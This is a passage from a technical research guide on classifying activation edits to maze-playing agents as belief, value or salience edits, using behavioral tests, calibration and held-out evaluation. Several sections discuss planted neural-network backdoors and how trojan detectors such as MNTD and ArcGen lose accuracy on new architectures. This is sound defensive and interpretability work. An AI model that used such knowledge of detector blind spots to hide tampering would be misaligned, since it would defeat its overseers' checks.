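A clamped edit that adds a vector can behave either way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in the log odds that a language model gives to a concept, added to the context's contribution. In its experiments, the odds of behavior matching a persona rose with steering strength roughly as this model predicts. With long contexts, though, the behavior was close to its ceiling at every steering strength.

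If the mouse's belief works similarly, an edit that takes p from 0.9 to 0.2 divides the odds by 36. An agent that computes its belief afresh at each step would again have odds of 9 × 99/36 = 24.75 after the crumbs, and would go left. But an agent that carries its belief forward, as DreamerV3 may do in hₜ, would divide the odds by 36 again at the next step. That would reduce them to about 0.69, and the mouse would go right by 7.9 to 4.1. The experimenter should therefore record whether each clamped edit adds or overwrites.

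One-off value edits cause a different problem, because PlaNet's reward head has no memory. Lowering the value of cheese for one step affects only one decision, whereas a one-off belief edit can last longer because the latent state carries it forward. At the step after a value edit, the mouse plans with cheese worth 10 again and turns back if it can, whether or not there are crumbs. Each trial with crumbs therefore needs a matching trial without them, and the test result is the difference between the two.

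### A changed reward elsewhere

Moving the coin to the left arm appears to separate the two edits, which the crumbs could not do. After the clamped belief edit, left scores 4 and right scores 8, so the mouse still goes right. After the value edit, left scores 2.9 and right scores 0.1, so it goes left.

However, this test works only because the belief edit was stronger. Moving the coin adds 2 points to the left arm and takes 2 from the right, which shifts the gap between them by 4 points after either edit. That is enough to reverse the choice after the value edit, which had put the right arm 1.2 points ahead, but not after the belief edit, which had put it 8 points ahead. If the experimenter matches the edits' initial effects, as the section on making edits recommends, by lowering p only to 0.54, the belief edit also puts the right arm 1.2 points ahead, at 6.6 against 5.4. Moving the coin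 to the left then puts the left arm 2.8 points ahead for both mice, so both go left.

A better test adds a second piece of cheese, in plain view, to the left arm to check whether the edit changed how much the mouse values cheese. The mouse with the value edit gains only 1 point from the new piece and still goes right, since the right arm scores 2.1 and the left 1.9. The mouse with the weaker belief edit goes left, where it scores 15.4 compared with 6.6 on the right. Even the one with p = 0.2 goes left, with 12 compared with 10.

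Which object to change depends on what the value edit did. If it had made the coin worth 16 instead of making cheese worth 1, the right arm would lead by 17 to 9, the same 8-point gap that the belief edit to 0.2 produces. Moving the coin would then put the other arm ahead by 25 to 1, and the test would separate the edits even though they were matched. For an edit of unknown type, the experimenter has to try both objects.

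Two problems can spoil these tests. First, an agent that has only seen mazes with one piece of cheese may take a second piece as evidence about where the first one is, and so abandon a false belief created by a one-off edit. Second, a clamped edit that overwrites the whole latent state stops the agent from registering any new object, so the clamp should affect only the part of the state that represents where the hidden cheese is.

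### Changed routes and starting points

The experimenter can separate salience from value by hiding the coin behind a screen after the mouse has seen it. If the agent remembers the coin, its scores stay the same, so the mice with belief and value edits still go right. The mouse with the salience edit goes left because the edit has nothing visible to act on. If the agent forgets the coin, the mouse with the value edit also goes left, by 0.9 to 0.1. A probe for the coin's position can show whether the latent state still represents it.

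Walls can also help detect a salience edit. Suppose the route to the right arm now begins with several steps to the left. A planner with a belief or value edit should take the detour. A salience edit favors every step that shortens the straight-line distance to the coin, so the mouse may press against the wall nearest the coin.

Changing the mouse's starting point can show whether an edit concerns a place. If the mouse starts on the far side of the right arm, so that the arm is to its left, an edit to its beliefs about cheese should still send it to that arm. An edit that only favors the action "right" will send it away from the arm. Such edits are a real possibility, since the maze agent's channel 121 pushes the agent up.

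Changing the starting point can also reveal beliefs about dynamics. Suppose an edit makes the mouse believe that the two passages cross, so that the right passage leads to the left arm. The mouse turns right because it wants the cheese on the left, and the crumbs only make it more determined. If it starts where other passages lead to both arms, the edit no longer matters and it goes to the left arm. A mouse that believes the cheese is on the right would still go to the right arm.

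### The critic's estimate

The agent's estimate of its future reward differs between edits that lead to the same choice. At the original fork, the agent should expect a reward of 9 without an edit, 10 after the belief edit and 2.1 after the value edit. After the salience edit, the estimate should still be 9, because the pull doesn't change any reward or belief. PlaNet has no critic, but the best score its search finds can serve as the estimate.

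DreamerV3's critic takes the latent state as input, so a belief edit to that state reaches the critic. Because a value edit to the actor doesn't reach the critic, the critic would still predict 9, just as it would after a salience edit.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used a critic in a similar way in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, but they didn't edit activations. They trained an agent on a fast version of Crafter with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy and a critic but no explicit world model. They then changed one feature of a recorded game state at a time and checked whether the critic ranked the resulting states in the expected order.

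Collecting a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. If the critic had only learned to associate diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would raise its estimate with or without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states recorded just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, one for every combination of diamond and pickaxe being present or absent. The version with both had the highest estimate 95.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random ranking. In the equivalent test for iron and a stone pickaxe, the version with both ranked highest in 87.7% of states. The critic ranked ripe plants above unripe ones 99.3% of the time, but guessing would give 50% because there were only two states to rank.

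They also found a confound in the critic's value estimate, which depends on the inventory as a sign of how much of the game's limited reward remains. In 89% of the pairs they tested, a late-game inventory lowered the estimated value of both early and late scenes. A pickaxe can therefore lower the estimate even when it is useful, and the agent usually gives a lower value to a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe. An experimenter who added an object to the maze could misread the critic for the same reason.

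The choice of replacement object also affects the test. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine, so the swap added something useful as well as removing the diamond. At the fork, the experimenter could compare several replacements for the coin. The critic's estimate is also an internal reading, so a classifier meant to work from behavior alone should not receive it.

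### What each edit should do

In this table, the value and salience edits are clamped. Each pair of numbers gives the left arm's score, then the right arm's, both including the salience pull.

| Test | One-off belief edit (p = 0.2) | Clamped belief edit (p = 0.2) | Value edit (cheese worth 1) | Salience edit (toward the coin) | What blurs the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Right (2, 10) | Right (2, 10) | Right (0.9, 2.1) | Right (9, 12) | Unequal strengths |
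| Evidence for left, 99 to 1 | Left (9.6, 2.4) | Right (2, 10) | Right (1.0, 2.0) | Right (10.0, 11.0) | The agent can't use the clue; the edit wears off without it |
| Coin moves left | Right (4, 8) | Right (4, 8) | Left (2.9, 0.1) | Left (20, 1) | Matching the edits removes the difference between belief and value |
| Second cheese on the left | Left (12, 10) | Left (12, 10) | Right (1.9, 2.1) | Left (19, 12) | Two pieces are unfamiliar; the clamp hides the new one |
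| Screen hides the coin | Right (2, 10) | Right (2, 10) | Right (0.9, 2.1) | Left (9, 3) | The agent forgets the coin |
| Detour to the right arm | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it, if the extra distance costs little | May get stuck near the coin | The agent is bad at detours |
| New starting point | Right arm | Right arm | Right arm | Toward the coin, if visible | The edit works only in familiar places |
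| Estimated future reward | 10 | 10 | 2.1 | 9 | The edit doesn't reach the critic |

A random edit has no predicted row of responses. Some random edits will match one of these patterns by chance, and the experimenter needs to know how often this happens.

### A value edit that imitates a belief edit

Economists have a similar problem when they try to infer beliefs from choices. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose paralyzed husband may recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her willingness to bet on his recovery depends both on how likely she thinks it is and on how much she would value the winnings.

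Let μ(s) be a person's probability for state s, and u(s) the utility of some outcome in that state. For any other set of probabilities μ̃ that rules out no state, the same choices follow from the utilities

ũ(s) = u(s) × μ(s)/μ̃(s)

Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so every expected utility does too. Tsakas gives a slightly more general formula that also allows a constant for each state and an overall scale.

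At the fork, the belief edit changed the probabilities to 0.2 for the left arm and 0.8 for the right. Suppose an agent instead keeps the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but values cheese at 10 × 0.2/0.9 = 2.22 on the left and 10 × 0.8/0.1 = 80 on the right. It scores the left arm at 0.9 × 2.22 = 2 and the right at 0.1 × 80 + 2 = 10, the same scores as after the belief edit.

Evidence can separate these two mice, but if it is too strong, both make the same choice. After a clue that favors the left by 20 to 1, the mouse with the belief edit goes left by 8.3 to 3.7, while the other mouse goes right by 2.44 to 2.21. At 99 to 1, both go left, the other mouse by 2.22 to 2.09. The experimenter should use clues of several strengths and find the point at which each mouse switches.

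The evidence test can't detect one version of the value edit. Suppose the edit also changes the coin's value, to 0.44 if the cheese is on the left and 16 if it is on the right. The coin's expected value is still 2. After the 99-to-1 clue, this agent's scores are 2.22 and 0.55, the same ratio as the belief-edited agent's 9.6 and 2.4. The ratios match after any clue, because the clue multiplies the same products in both agents. The test therefore relies on the coin being worth the same wherever the cheese is. An experimenter who made the value edit knows whether that is true, but someone testing an edit of unknown type does not.

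Tsakas proposes a solution that uses a second uncertain event, called a proxy. In his example, the husband is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving the drug, and the wife knows this. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment, given his health, reveal her probabilities without distortion. Let q be the overall chance of the drug, a its probability if he recovers, and b its probability if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery is then

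p = (q − b)/(a − b)

If her bets show a = 2/3 and b = 1/4, then p = (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.667 − 0.25) = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, her belief given that he has the placebo is (1/3 × 0.6)/0.5 = 0.4. Tsakas treats this as the belief she would have had without the trial.

For the mouse, the proxy could be a hidden lamp that is green half the time and whose color is related to where the cheese is. The agent would need a way to bet on the color at the end of each arm. Its probabilities would also have to be consistent with each other, and an edit that changes p without changing a and b would make them inconsistent.

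Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, showed that choices under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. The method uses how often each choice occurs, and Tsakas objects that it needs many independent observations. This is much less of an obstacle in a simulator, which can reset the maze thousands of times. But the theory assumes that agents update by Bayes' rule, and an edited network may not.

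### Reward and transition changes in people

The predictions in the table also assume that the agent works out a new choice whenever its situation changes. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested how far people do this. In the first experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three images that ended in a reward, and learned which of two starting images led to the larger reward.

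The participants then saw sequences that began with a middle image. In some games the final rewards had swapped places (reward revaluation). In others the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle image now led to the other's ending (transition revaluation). Finally, the participants rated the starting images again, without having seen them since the change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers traditionally took success on either task as a sign of planning, because the participant has to connect a starting image to a change later in the sequence.

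An agent that plans with a complete model should handle reward revaluation and transition revaluation equally well, and an agent that stores only the value of each starting image should fail at both. People adjusted their preferences after both changes, but more after reward revaluation. They also took longer to answer after transition revaluation. In control games where nothing changed, their preferences didn't shift significantly.

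Momennejad and colleagues explain the difference by combining planning with a successor representation, the basis of the successor-feature agents described earlier. It stores M(s, s′), the discounted number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects when starting from s. In a simplified form of the equation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the value of a state is

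V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over the later states s′

Suppose a starting image leads to ending A, worth 10, while ending B is worth 1. If the rewards swap, R(A) becomes 1 and V for the starting image falls to 1 at once. If the transitions swap instead, the stored M still connects the starting image to A, so V stays at 10 even though the image now leads to B. V remains wrong until the agent experiences the new sequence from the start or corrects M by simulating that sequence.

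A second experiment tested whether the results could arise simply because people find transitions harder to learn than rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward changed which action was best in a middle room. They had to learn only about a reward, but M was out of date because it assumed the old action. They switched their first choice less often than after ordinary reward revaluation and about as often as after transition revaluation, which difficulty in learning transitions can't explain.

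### Why a stored policy can fail

The same edit can therefore produce different behavior in agents that store different things. A successor-feature agent with a value edit would respond immediately to a change in the coin's value, but might keep taking its old route after a wall moved. An experimenter who expected it to replan could mistake the value edit for a clamped belief edit.

DreamerV3's actor, which acts without searching, stores even more of the decision. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that model-free methods have to relearn their policy when the environment's dynamics change, which a frozen actor can't do.

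Suppose the coin was always on the right during training. When the experimenter moves it to the left, PlaNet can simulate both arms and find the better one, provided its world model handles the new position. DreamerV3's actor was never trained to go left for a coin, so it may keep going right regardless of the edit. If the coin's position had varied in training, the actor could pass the test without planning, because the correct response would already be in its weights.

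Contrary evidence should be a fairer test of DreamerV3. Its encoder and sequence model run at every step, so the crumbs can change the latent state, and the actor has learned in training what to do when the cheese seems to be on the left. Changing the coin's value is the hardest case, because the actor cannot respond if nothing in the picture indicates the new value.

The experimenter should run every test on the unedited agent first and keep only the mazes where it responds correctly. Momennejad and colleagues similarly excluded people who had not learned the original task. The choice of mazes should never depend on how edited agents behave, because that would remove the failures the experimenter needs to count.

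### Measuring how often a test is wrong

Before calibrating a test, the experimenter has to fix what counts as a response, such as the probability of going left rising by at least 0.3 when crumbs are present. The next step is to apply the test to many labeled edits and count the responses for each type. Suppose 170 of 200 one-off belief edits produce the response, and so do 24 of 200 value edits. The estimated rates are 0.85 and 0.12. The approximate standard error of a rate r from n independent edits is

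√(r(1 − r)/n)

or about 0.025 and 0.023 here. A response is 0.85/0.12, or about 7, times as likely after a belief edit as after a value edit.

The probability that an edit is a belief edit depends on both that ratio and how common each type of edit is. If belief and value edits are equally common, an edit that produces the response is about 88% likely to be a belief edit. If only one edit in ten is a belief edit and the rest are value edits, the figure is 44%, so most of the edits that produce the response would be value edits. The experimenter also needs the response rates for clamped, salience and random edits, and for unedited agents, whose choices vary by chance too.

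Repeated trials of one edit are not independent. Suppose the experimenter tests 20 edits in 100 mazes each, and the correlation between two trials of the same edit is ρ = 0.3. With m trials per edit, the effective number of observations is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 65

Making more edits would improve the estimate much more than running more mazes. Similarly, training more agents would help more than playing more games with one agent. Naderi and colleagues report a 95% interval of 94.9% to 96.3% for their diamond test, but every state came from games played by one trained agent. The interval describes how the result might vary across that agent's games. It doesn't account for variation between training runs, and a second run could produce a critic with a different success rate.

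Error rates measured on PlaNet may also be wrong for DreamerV3, because DreamerV3's actor can fail tests that a planner passes. The experimenter should calibrate each test for each kind of agent, using several training runs of each, and report the error rates for one-off and clamped edits separately. If DreamerV3 responds to a test the same way after belief and value edits, the test may still help detect salience edits, and the next stage can combine it with other tests.

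## Training and scoring a classifier of edits

Behavioral tests err in different ways, so an experimenter needs to combine several. A classifier trained on labeled edits can do this by using an edit's measured effects to estimate the probability that it belongs to each type. Nobody appears to have built one yet, but researchers have trained similar classifiers to detect other kinds of tampering with neural networks, and their results suggest where this one could go wrong.

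### One row per edit

The training data is a table with one row for each edit. This is how the entries might look for a bonus added to PlaNet's reward head:

| Column | Example entry | Does the classifier receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Value | Only as the answer to learn |
| Agent | PlaNet, training run 3 | No, it is for splitting the data |
| Environment | Mazes with one cheese and one key | No, it is for splitting the data |
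| Site and method | Bonus added to the reward head's output | No, it gives away the label |
| Size and timing | Bonus of 4, clamped from step 6 | No, it is for checking shortcuts |
| Test results | Response to contrary evidence, +0.02; to a changed reward, +0.41 | Yes |
| Internal measurements | Change in surprise, 0 | Only in a second version |

The site of an edit has to be hidden from the classifier because the experimenter used it to assign the label. A classifier that received the site could score perfectly by learning that edits to the reward head are value edits, but that rule would be useless for an edit of unknown type.

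Each test result compares the edited agent with the unedited one. Let p be the probability of the action that the test is meant to encourage. The entry is then

x = (p_edited, test − p_edited, no test) − (p_unedited, test − p_unedited, no test)

If contrary evidence raises the edited mouse's probability of going left from 0.40 to 0.85, and the unedited mouse's from 0.80 to 0.90, the entry is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Repeated trials of one edit aren't independent, so each edit gets one row containing its average result over 100 mazes.

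A simple classifier is enough to start with. Logistic regression multiplies the test results x by a set of weights for each type k and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(k | x) = exp(w_k · x + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The weights show which tests the classifier relies on. A more flexible classifier could more easily memorize the few agents that a small research group can train.

### Activations or measured effects

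An experimenter could instead give the classifier the agent's raw activations before and after the edit. These contain more detail, but their format is specific to one architecture. PlaNet's latent state and a layer of DreamerV3's actor have different sizes, and their entries represent different things. Two separately trained agents with the same architecture can also store the same fact in different places. A classifier trained on one agent's activations would therefore mostly be useful for labeling more edits to that agent, and the experimenter can usually label those from the site of the edit.

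Measured effects can be compared between agents. Any agent that acts in a maze can take the behavioral tests. If the experimenter can read the agent's predictions, the row can also include the change in surprise, meaning how badly the agent predicts the next picture. Another internal measurement is the share of an edit's effect that passes through a particular part of the agent. To find it, the experimenter runs the edited agent again with that part's output held at its unedited value:

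share = 1 − (effect with the part held fixed) / (total effect)

Suppose an edit raises the probability of going right from 0.20 to 0.60, but only to 0.25 when PlaNet's reward head receives the latent states that the unedited world model predicts. The share of the edit's effect that passes through the predicted states is 1 − 0.05/0.40, or about 0.88. Measuring the share that passes through the reward head's output would not distinguish belief edits from value edits, because PlaNet's search compares only predicted rewards and both kinds of edit act through them.

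The share becomes unstable when the total effect is small. In a modular agent, it also adds little information beyond where the edit was made, since an edit to the latent state must act through the latent state. The experimenter should therefore train one classifier on behavior alone and another that also receives internal measurements, and report both scores.

Classifiers that use only outputs can do well on a related task. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognize edits that change a language model's answers to particular questions. The labels were five types of edit, including factual updates, misinformation and bias, plus a "non-edited" class. Some classifiers received the model's activations, while others received only the question, the answer and the probabilities of the answer's words.

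Each classifier's score is its F1, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, logistic regression on activations scored 0.84, 0.83 and 0.85 for three editing methods, and one of the output-only classifiers scored 0.86, 0.76 and 0.82. The average over 92 trials, with all the classifiers and four language models, was 0.745.

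### Shortcuts and their controls

A classifier can score highly without learning the difference between types of edit if something easier to detect varies along with the type. In Li and colleagues' data, the types differ in subject matter, so a question about women's role in the world suggests a bias edit before the model has answered. Two of their findings would fit a classifier that relied partly on the subject. Its accuracy depended only weakly on whether the edits had worked, and the hardest class to recognize was "non-edited", whose questions covered subjects similar to those of the edits. Li and colleagues interpret the first finding instead as a sign that failed edits still leave traces. The same problem would arise in the maze if every value edit were about keys and every belief edit were about cheese.

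The classifier could also use the size of an edit as a shortcut. Edits matched by their first effect on behavior, as the section on making edits recommends, can have very different norms (the lengths of the added vectors). A longer vector may disturb the agent more, and the classifier could recognize the disturbance. Pairing every edit with a random edit of the same norm at the same site controls for this.

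Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, show why this control is needed. Their agent was a language model that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid described in text. They edited its activations over the last 12 or so tokens (pieces of text) of its reasoning. A separate network could predict from these activations how decided the agent was between its four moves. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal norm.

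Without the random direction to compare against, 3.6% could have looked like a weak but real effect. If an edit does no better than the random edit paired with it, the experimenter shouldn't keep its intended label in the training data. Okcu and colleagues caution that they tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, and had no steering direction known to work in this model. Copying in the whole 12-token state from another decision was more effective, producing that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

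The layer of an edit can confound the classifier's results because layers respond differently to any disturbance. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained language models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations. When they used a layer a quarter of the way through one model, it reported an added vector in every trial, including those without one. When they used layers from halfway onward, it detected at least 95% of added vectors. To control for the layer, the experimenter should make random edits at every site and, where possible, more than one type of edit at the same site.

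Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that a detector can use the way an edit was made as a shortcut. Their detector rejected 94% of random vectors matched for norm, so it wasn't relying on size. But it recognized vectors made by a new method only if they pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors. It detected 91% of vectors from one method (cosine similarity to the training vectors of 0.86) and 1% from another (0.29). An edit classifier could similarly learn to recognize substituted latent states instead of false beliefs, so the experimenter should make each type of edit by at least two methods and leave one out of training.

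The timing of an edit can also reveal its type. One-off belief edits last longer when the cheese is out of sight, so an experimenter who chooses the moments that work best will tend to make them at particular steps. To control for this, the experimenter can draw the steps for every type from the same distribution, and can also train a second classifier on time alone to measure how well timing predicts the type. Okcu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their prediction of decidedness, which had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true value. The length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64 and the position within it 0.37, so a simple count could provide much of what looked like a reading of the agent's state.

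Finally, an edit may just make the agent worse at everything. Okcu and colleagues changed the agent's move in up to 29.2% of cases by skipping part of one layer, an intervention with no intended target. If value edits often damaged the mouse's ability to walk around walls and belief edits didn't, a classifier could separate them by counting collisions. The experimenter should measure how well each edited agent does in mazes that don't contain the edited object, then compare edits that reduce performance by similar amounts. The comparison should include random edits that reduce performance by the same amount, so that the classifier can't identify any type of edit from clumsiness alone.

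To check for all of these shortcuts at once, the experimenter trains a classifier on only norm, layer, time step and general competence. If this classifier labels 70% of edits correctly and the full classifier labels 75%, the behavioral tests have added little.

### What to hold out

To measure how well the classifier labels edits to unfamiliar agents, the experimenter has to hold out whole groups of rows. If the experimenter instead tests on a random fifth of the rows, every agent in the test set will also be in the training set, often in the same mazes, so the score will measure only how well the classifier labels more edits to familiar agents. Holding out an environment tests whether the classifier has learned the layout of particular mazes. Holding out a training run (a random seed) tests whether it has learned the quirks of one network. Holding out an architecture is the hardest test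 and the most relevant, because the aim is to label edits to agents of a different kind.

The best evidence on how much performance a classifier loses on a new architecture comes from backdoor detection. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on a picture, and then gives an answer that an attacker chose. Researchers can plant backdoors themselves, so they know the correct label for each network in their training data, as the experimenter does for edits to a modular agent.

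*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced MNTD, which trains a classifier on many networks, some with backdoors and some without. The classifier receives each network's outputs for the same set of inputs, and training also adjusts these inputs to make the two groups easier to separate. The paper reports that MNTD generalizes well to kinds of backdoor not in its training data.

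It generalizes much worse to new architectures. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained MNTD and their own method, ArcGen, on 256 clean and 256 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from each of three architectures. They then tested both methods on new networks from those architectures and three others. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

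| Architecture | In the training data? | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.62 |

MNTD's average fell from 0.91 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. ArcGen's fell about half as much, from 0.98 to 0.80. Testing MNTD only on new networks of familiar architectures would have missed its drop.

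ArcGen works by removing signs of the architecture from the classifier's input. It passes each network's outputs through extra layers, and a second classifier tries to guess the architecture from the result. Training adjusts the extra layers to reduce

L_detect − λL_arch

where L_detect is the error in finding backdoors, L_arch is the second classifier's error, and λ sets the balance between them. The layers therefore learn to keep information about backdoors while making the architecture hard to guess. Another loss pulls together the results for networks that have the same backdoor but different architectures. An experimenter could adapt this for edits by making the same one, such as moving the represented cheese two squares left, in both PlaNet and DreamerV3. If one architecture supplied most of the value edits, though, hiding the architecture would hide part of the label too.

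The choice of training architectures also made a large difference. ArcGen scored 0.83 on EfficientNetB0 when Yang and colleagues trained it on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 alone, but 0.62 when they trained it on the three architectures in the table. With a different set of three, it scored 0.90. They leave the reason for future work, but the result suggests that adding another architecture doesn't always help.

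Changing the data as well as the architecture lowers a detector's performance further. In a separate experiment on photographs, ArcGen's average AUC on five new architectures was 0.86 when the detector's training networks and the test networks had learned the same ten categories, and 0.78 when they had learned different ones. If an edit classifier is moved to a new agent and new mazes at once, both changes will probably lower its performance.

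*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Teams submitted detectors in a series of rounds, and the organizers ran them on networks the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues also took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on the networks from the other two rounds. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly in the others, although one team's later entries carried over better. Moving from images to language took the teams significant extra work.

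Even a program as large as TrojAI can cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. For one round, Reese and colleagues estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different networks, and they had around 300 to analyze. A study of edits might have three architectures with five training runs each. Holding out one architecture at a time would then give only three measurements of how well the classifier transfers, so the experimenter should report each one, not only the average.

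The organizers scored entries during a round on one set of hidden networks and tested the best detectors on a second set, which let them check whether teams had learned about the first set through repeated submissions. In the round they examined, detectors often did better on the training networks than on either hidden set, but no better on the first hidden set than on the second. An experimenter who keeps revising the behavioral tests similarly needs to hold back some agents and use them only once, at the end.

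### Mixed, neither and cannot tell

A classifier whose only labels are "belief", "value" and "salience" will assign one of them to every edit, including random ones, so it needs three more labels.

"Mixed" is for edits that change more than one thing, such as swapping TD-MPC2's task vector in all five of its parts. The experimenter can make more examples by applying a belief edit and a value edit together. "Neither" is for edits that fit none of the three types, including most random edits and edits with no effect. Both labels need plenty of training examples. Li and colleagues' classifiers tended to mistake unedited knowledge for edited knowledge, and an edit classifier could similarly mislabel random edits as belief or value edits.

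Even the labels for "neither" will contain some errors. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a network might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that association like a trigger. A detector that flags such a network is wrong according to the label, but it has found a real weakness. Similarly, a random edit could happen to lower the value of cheese. The experimenter should run the four checks from the earlier section on random edits too, and set aside any that show a clear pattern.

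"Cannot tell" describes the evidence rather than the edit, unlike the other answers. Without a separate "mixed" option, a probability of 0.5 each for belief and value could mean either that the edit is mixed or that the tests failed to separate the two. With that option, an even split more clearly indicates doubt. A simple rule is to return "cannot tell" whenever the highest probability is below a cutoff, which the experimenter chooses using agents outside both the training set and the final test set. The classifier should also return "cannot tell" when the unedited agent fails the tests. This is the only justified answer for pairs of belief and value edits that produce identical behavior.

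The experimenter has to report how often the classifier answers as well as how often it is right. Suppose it labels all 1,000 edits and gets 800 right. With a cutoff, it might label only 600 and get 570 right. It gives fewer correct labels but makes 30 mistakes instead of 200, which is better for someone who plans to act on the labels.

### When half the "value" verdicts are wrong

As with a single test, the reliability of a verdict depends on how common each type of edit is. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of value edits (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90% of all other edits (its specificity). If 100 out of 1,000 edits are value edits, it labels 90 of them correctly. It also mislabels 90 of the other 900 as value edits, so half of its 180 "value" verdicts are wrong.

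In general, if a fraction π of the edits are value edits, the probability that a "value" verdict is right is

(sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

If half the edits were value edits, the same classifier's "value" labels would be right 90% of the time. When only one edit in ten is a value edit, it would need a specificity of about 98.9% to reach 90%. If moving to a new architecture reduced both its sensitivity and specificity to 70%, 1,000 edits with the same one-in-ten share would produce 70 correct "value" labels and 270 false ones, so only about a fifth would be right.

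The classifier's probabilities need a similar correction, because an experimenter will usually train it on roughly equal numbers of each type of edit. If half the training edits were value edits, but only a tenth of the edits it will classify are, a predicted probability of 0.9 should fall to 0.5. Nobody knows how common each type is among edits to end-to-end policies, so the experimenter should report results for several values of π.

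AUC doesn't show this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors or value edits are. TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave the correct answer. Always answering 0.5 scores about 0.69. A single prediction that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, as much as about 44 predictions that give it 0.9. According to Reese and colleagues, this encouraged teams to keep their predictions near 0.5, and the program switched to AUC. For edits, cross-entropy is still worth reporting alongside AUC, because the correction for π works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

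## Whether an end-to-end policy has separate beliefs and values

A classifier trained on PlaNet and DreamerV3 will label any edit as a belief edit or a value edit, including an edit to the maze agent. For PlaNet, the experimenter can check the label against a record of what they changed. The maze agent has no part assigned to beliefs or values, so the label can be correct only if training happened to separate the two.

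An end-to-end policy may not have separate beliefs and values. Suppose a network consists of many small rules, one of which is "if there is a yellow patch up and to the left, make 'left' more likely". An edit that strengthens this rule sends the mouse left more often. The correct label for this edit is "neither". The mouse doesn't act as if the cheese had moved, because it still goes right when the patch is on the right, and it doesn't act as if it liked cheese more, because that would strengthen the pull in every direction. A classifier that confidently labeled the edit "value" would be wrong, even if it had never made a mistake on PlaNet.

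The label "belief edit" is correct only if part of the network represents a fact that many decisions use. The label "value edit" requires a part that represents the worth of an outcome and can change while the facts stay the same. There is much more evidence for the first kind of representation than for the second.

### Recovering a world model from behavior

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also consist of alternatives, where achieving either one counts as success.

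The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the true state. It also assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then an algorithm that only queries the policy can produce an estimate P̂ with

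|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the estimate's error is at most 0.19 with goals up to depth 11 and at most 0.06 with goals up to depth 101.

The algorithm offers the agent bets. Suppose a mouse is on a slippery square where stepping left succeeds with probability 0.8. The goal is to return to the square and step left ten times, and the mouse has to commit to either at most r successes or more than r. When r is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so an optimal mouse chooses it. When r is 8, the mouse switches to "at most 8", which has a probability of 0.62. An observer who sees only the switch can work out that the probability of a successful step is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more repetitions narrow the range.

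Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

They also proved that the result fails for agents that care only about the outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover the maze agent either, because that agent takes no goal as input and nobody can offer it a bet.

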